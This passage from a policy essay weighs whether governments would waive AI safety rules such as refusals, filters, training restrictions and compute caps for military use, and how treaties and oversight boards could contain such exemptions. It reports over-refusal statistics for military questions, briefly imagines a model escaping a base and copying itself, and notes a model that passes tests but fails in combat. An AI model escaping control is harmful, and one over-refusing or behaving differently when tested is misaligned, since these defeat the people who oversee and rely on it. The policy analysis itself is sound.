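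The September ruling could still affect future disputes over capability penalties. The majority treated Anthropic's power to shape Claude through training as part of the supply chain risk, although the disputed restrictions were only contractual. A refusal trained into a model denies a function more directly than a contract does. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could argue that any supplier insisting on such a refusal is also a supply chain risk, even if its only motive is safety. No court has yet decided such a case.

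## Whether capability penalties on AI would be waived for defense

No government appears to have faced a binding safety rule that makes its own military's AI less capable. A forecast of what one would do has to rely on precedents from other fields. The argument from precedent has five premises:

1. Some safety rules would make AI models worse at military work.
2. Armed forces buy AI for its performance, so they would resist those rules.
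3. Governments will not accept a handicap that rival states avoid.
4. Officials have legal ways to grant exemptions, and secrecy protects them from scrutiny.
5. A government can exempt the military's version of a model and keep the rule for everyone else.

If all five claims are true, governments will waive capability penalties for defense, and the civilian rules will survive. The claim about legal routes has the most support, and the claim about separate versions has the least, because it is false for some of the most important safety measures.

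### How much performance safeguards cost

Refusals are the easiest capability penalty to measure. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tested 31 public models on 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote to resemble common requests from soldiers. The models refused between 26% and 98% of the questions outright, and 23 of the 31 refused more than half.

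These rates overstate the problem for everyday work, because the veterans deliberately wrote questions that a model might consider unsafe. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and benefits if commercial ones look unsuitable. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test based on military doctrine, found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 almost never refused. On the same test, DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories of doctrine, though it had refused least often in the veterans' test. The size of the penalty depends heavily on the model and the questions.

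A rule that removed knowledge or skill from a model could reduce its usefulness much more than a refusal, which withholds only one answer. No published test seems to have measured how much such a rule would reduce performance on military tasks.

### Safeguards that commanders want

Measures that make a model follow instructions, stop on command and report its own mistakes have military value, because a weapon that doesn't respond to commands endangers the people who use it. The Pentagon already has a safety standard, MIL-STD-882, which calls for eliminating hazards where possible and minimizing the rest.

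Some supporters of military AI want to keep such safeguards. The one-page bill summary *AI Guardrails Act* (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026) calls for fielding AI "at speed and at scale" but also for testing that shows the systems work. The bill would ban three military uses: launching or detonating nuclear weapons, mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous weapons without human involvement.

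Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that lower safety standards for AI would weaken the military, because adversaries could exploit unreliable models. They blame AI companies and some AI safety groups for using talk of an arms race to justify those lower standards. They say the United States set strict limits on nuclear risk even while racing the Soviet Union, though this is more accurate for commercial nuclear power than for the self-regulated weapons plants.

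Whether a safeguard would be waived also depends on whom it protects. A commander has good reason to keep a model's ability to stop on command, but less reason to keep its refusal to explain how to disable a power grid. The military would probably try to remove such refusals and keep the controls that protect its own forces.

A military can drop even a safeguard that protects soldiers if its benefits are hard to see. An AI model might behave well in every test and fail only in combat, so a commander in a hurry could remove the safeguard without knowing what it had been preventing.

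### Rivalry and loss of control

The Department of War's January 2026 strategy calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and orders monthly reports on how quickly the department's leading AI projects reach users. Officials who think this way will resist anything that slows their own side.

The American lead in AI is short enough to worry defense officials. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the best US models about seven months ahead of China's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A US-only rule could therefore erase that lead if it delayed new models by more than half a year, but probably not if it only lowered their task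 success by a few percent.

Rivalry is a weaker reason to waive a safety measure that prevents a loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own goals and people cannot stop it. Hanford mostly harmed its own region, but a model that escaped from a military base could copy itself to computers anywhere, including those of the country that built it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a government project to build very powerful AI could damage national security more than the current private race does if the government ran it without enough caution and security.

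That argument restrains officials only if they believe it. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate an AI treaty would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. An official who shares the January strategy's view that moving too slowly is the greater danger would see a waiver as a way to reduce risk.

### Legal routes and secrecy

Officials could easily find a legal way to waive capability penalties for defense, because most AI laws already exclude military uses and Pentagon officials can waive many of the department's own requirements. Secrecy would make a waiver harder to challenge. For example, the January strategy lists further projects to accelerate in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell what those projects are or which safety steps they skip.

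A complete ban on a technology might be harder to avoid. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would prohibit any "person or entity" from developing superintelligent AI, and their summary mentions no defense exemption. The ban might not bind the Pentagon, because under sovereign immunity "person" may not cover a federal agency. Contractors would not have that protection, and private companies train the leading models. Unless the bill explicitly addressed federal agencies, the government might be free to build superintelligence with its own staff but not through contractors.

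Congress could also make waivers harder to get. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (October 2026), the Center for American Progress urges lawmakers to include safety requirements in the next annual defense act. But the easiest ways to get a waiver are still available.

### Which measures a developer can lift for defense alone

The later a safety measure acts in the life of a model, the more easily a developer can remove it for one customer.

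| Where the measure acts | Example | Can defense alone have an exempt copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter at the point of use | Software that blocks dangerous questions or answers | Yes, at little cost |
| Restriction on autonomy | A person must approve each command before an AI agent runs it | Yes, usually by changing the agent's permissions |
| Change late in training | Extra training that teaches a finished model to refuse | Yes, at moderate cost |
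| Change from the start of training | Leaving hazardous material out of the training data | Only with substantial retraining or a second model |
| Limit on computing power | A cap on the size of a training run | Only with a separate run, or an exemption for the whole model |

Filters are separate from the model. In the veterans' test, some models returned blank answers, which FitzGerald and colleagues attributed to filters. They noted that a developer can remove filters much more easily than trained behavior. Anthropic similarly gave national security customers a monitor that could not block anything.

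Restrictions on autonomy mostly slow an agent down, because it has to wait for a person. The military can lift them on its own systems without changing what civilian users get. But an agent with wide permissions may act on other people's computers, so the exemption can affect outsiders even if nobody else has a copy of the model.

When a rule changes how a model is trained, the difficulty of making an exempt version for defense depends on which stage of training the rule affects. A developer first trains a large general model and then shapes its behavior in shorter stages. If the rule applies only to the later stages, the developer can make both versions from the same general model. If it keeps some material out of the original data, changing a setting afterward cannot restore that material, though further training might teach the model some of it. A rule that changed the whole training process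 could require a second run from the beginning.

A cap on computing power applies before a model is built. Legislators would adopt one because they thought a model above a certain size was dangerous in anyone's hands. A defense exemption would allow such a model to be built, and only security and sales restrictions would then keep it out of civilian use. A contained defense copy therefore works well for filters but poorly for measures aimed at the most serious dangers.

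### A worked example

Money determines whether a developer would build a separate defense model. In a hypothetical case where all the numbers are assumed, an unrestricted model completes 80 of every 100 tasks, and a new training rule lowers that by 10 percent, to 72. A second, unrestricted training run costs $2 billion. The defense contract is worth $200 million, the same as the ceiling of Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon. The developer has three choices.

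| Developer's choice | Tasks completed for defense | Tasks completed for civilians | Profit compared with one restricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One restricted model for everyone | 72 of 100 | 72 of 100 | Same |
| A restricted civilian model and an unrestricted defense model | 80 of 100 | 72 of 100 | $1.8–2 billion lower |
| One exempt model for everyone | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | Same or higher |

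The second run costs $2 billion, ten times what the contract brings in. If the Pentagon would have bought the restricted model anyway, the developer gains nothing from that spending. If the Pentagon would have refused it, the developer gains a $200 million contract but still loses $1.8 billion, so it would do better to give up the contract. Other suppliers would face similar costs.

A waiver for defense copies alone would therefore change nothing, because nobody would build a separate version for defense. If the military wanted a leading model, it would have to use the restricted one or persuade the government to exempt the model for all customers. Civilians would then also get the version that legislators had tried to prevent.

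The developer may want that exemption more than the Pentagon does. Suppose its civilian sales are $20 billion a year and fall in proportion to task success. The rule would then cost it $2 billion a year, ten times the value of the defense contract. The loss would be smaller if the rule also bound its competitors, because customers could not switch to a better model. But the developer would still have a reason to seek an exemption on defense grounds, and private plants have already received exemptions from air-pollution rules on security grounds.

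Different numbers can make a separate defense version worthwhile. This table assumes that the Pentagon refuses to buy the restricted model.

| Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|
| The defense version needs only a different final stage of training, at $20 million | The developer builds it, because the contract pays for it ten times over |
| The Pentagon pays for the second run | The developer builds it, if the Pentagon thinks 8 more successes per 100 tasks are worth $2 billion |
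| More than ten agencies or allies each sign a $200 million contract for the same version | The developer builds it |
| The rule cuts task success by half | The second run still loses money, but pressure for public funding or a full exemption grows |

The military could also wait for costs to fall. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. If costs fell at the same rate, the $2 billion run would cost $667 million after one year and $222 million after two. The contract would cover a separate, unrestricted version after a little over two years, but by then the restricted civilian model would probably be better than it.

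If the penalty were 10 percent, the military would probably accept the restricted model. It could repeat failed tasks or have people check the work, much as base firefighters made up for a weaker foam by using more of it. Extra effort would not help if the rule removed a capability that a mission depended on. The government would then have to choose between paying for a second training run and exempting the whole model. The defense budget could easily cover the $2 billion for a second run, but an exemption would cost nothing up front.

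### How civilian rules reach the military

In the example, a civilian rule affects the military even though the law allows a defense exemption. *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (Cheverton 2025) describes this kind of effect more generally. Cheverton, a former British defense ministry official, calls the boundaries of defense exemptions "porous" because the same technology serves civilian and military markets. Rules on general-purpose models could change what the military can buy even when military use is exempt. The military has few alternatives because a few companies dominate the market.

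Other civilian laws could have similar effects. Privacy and copyright law may limit the data available for training. Restrictions on police use of AI could shrink the market for surveillance tools, which would make the military's tools more expensive. A public register of commercial models might help an attacker learn which ones military systems rely on.

Cheverton's paper, which was sponsored by the AI company Primer AI, identifies possible effects but does not measure them. But its central claim follows from how companies build models. The paper also recommends that the military adopt civilian safety tools and technical standards where it can, especially in fields such as aviation, where military and civilian systems share space. That would reduce the number of exemptions the military needs.

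Defense demand can also change the models the public uses. The January strategy makes its 30-day delivery target a primary criterion for buying models. A supplier that has to remove safeguards for the military after each release will have more trouble meeting that deadline than one whose public model has few safeguards. If the contracts were large enough, suppliers might train fewer refusals into their public models.

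### Military projects under proposed international limits

The Council of Europe's AI treaty excludes defense. A treaty to limit the most powerful AI could hardly do the same, because each government would fear the others' military projects most.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Some existing models exceed the higher limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues name secret government-backed projects as one of the main threats to the agreement, so a military exemption would defeat its purpose.

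Efficiency gains would make such a treaty harder to enforce. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, then to give the same protection, a 16-chip limit would have to shrink to about five chips after one year and to less than one chip after three. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, which would cover military laboratories as well as companies.

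Nuclear inspections show how much governments may resist inspection. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have no unconditional right to enter any site they choose, and concerns about sovereignty limited the early inspections. The IAEA's model inspection agreement lets a country withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use it has not promised to avoid, such as fueling a submarine. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that governments did not agree on that model until 13 years after they founded the IAEA. The paper suggests that an AI agency could start with only the largest groups of chips and check a few at random for tampering.

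Governments would also have to verify military AI without exposing secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include limits on military models among the rules that countries might want to check. Inspectors would have to confirm that a country was using its declared chips as it claimed, and that it had no hidden data centers. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this:

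- security features built into the chips
- devices that record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The chip features and monitoring devices could in theory confirm that a model met a rule without revealing the model. Much of that technology does not exist yet or has had little testing. Governments could start using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence much sooner, but these may work less well on a military project because its staff are fewer, are more carefully vetted and could go to prison for revealing secrets. A country could reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy by keeping large AI data centers away from sensitive bases, so that inspectors would see less unrelated military activity.

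*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that countries should verify one another's military systems, not only check their own. It also suggests, as a hypothesis for further research, that computing power may be a better guide to risk in military AI than in AI generally. Countries would be tempted to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on a forbidden AI project, enough for a secret $2 billion training run, and possibly billions more on deceiving inspectors.

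A treaty's exit clause can work somewhat like a national-security exemption. Several arms treaties let a country withdraw if the country itself decides, as in a security finding, that extraordinary events threaten its interests. Finke recommends such a clause with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a leading AI data center so far took about that long. The notice would give other countries time to react before a rival gained a lead. But withdrawal frees the whole country from the treaty, not just one military project, and the other members may leave too.

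### Designs that could contain an exemption

If governments do exempt military AI, they can still limit the damage. The table compares five designs, all with some precedent in older fields.

| Design | Precedent | Benefit for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | One-year waivers in the pollution laws | Officials must justify the exemption again | An exempt model still exists after the waiver ends |
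| Public count | Proposed audit of flights that do not broadcast their position | Outsiders can see whether exemptions are spreading | A count reveals little about the risk of each exemption |
| Independent technical board | The Safety Board for nuclear weapons plants | Experts with access to secrets can check the reasons | Agencies can ignore a board that only advises |
| Separate facilities | The naval reactor program | The exempt version stays out of commercial products | High cost, and little protection if the model has network access |
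| Equivalent standard | Base conservation plans in place of protected habitat | The agency must control the same danger in another way | Somebody must judge whether the two protections are equal |

Time limits on waivers suit filters and permissions, since a developer can turn a filter back on when the waiver expires. They are much less effective for training rules and computing caps, because a model trained under a waiver keeps its abilities afterward. The waiver would have to require the agency to delete the model or lock it away at the end. Another problem, which Finke raises about treaties that expire on a fixed date, is that developers who expect a limit to end can prepare for a burst of work on the day it does.

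An agency could publish how many models it had exempted, from which kinds of rule and for how long, without naming the missions. This would take little effort and reveal few secrets. But exemptions can be counted this way only if the law requires a decision for each one, which a blanket exclusion like the one in the EU's AI Act does not.

A technical board for AI would need more power than the nuclear Safety Board has. At a minimum, it would need a legal right to test exempt models and enough members to keep working when a seat is vacant. The power to block exemptions would make it stronger still, but a commander might then have to wait for civilian experts' approval during a war. One compromise would let the military act at once and require the board to confirm the exemption within a few weeks.

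The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June 2026, contains a similar compromise. It covers high-risk military uses of AI, including support for lethal targeting and cyber operations that affect outside systems. A senior official would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had completed realistic tests, kept usable records and given operators a way to override the system. The Pentagon would normally notify Congress 15 days before first using such a system. In extraordinary circumstances, it could wait until 48 hours afterward, but it would have to explain the delay, and the testing requirement would still apply.

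The bill's requirements could also serve as an equivalent standard. Suppose a civilian rule requires models to refuse to help with cyberattacks. The government could exempt a military model on condition that only trained staff use it, it logs every request, and an operator can stop it at any time. This would give the military the answers it needs while keeping much of the protection that the refusals gave the public.

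A cap on computing power is harder to replace with other safeguards, because nobody has shown how to make a model above the cap safe. Scher and colleagues would lift their limits only after conditions such as years of proven success in alignment research were met, and a military laboratory that could meet that standard would not need an exemption.
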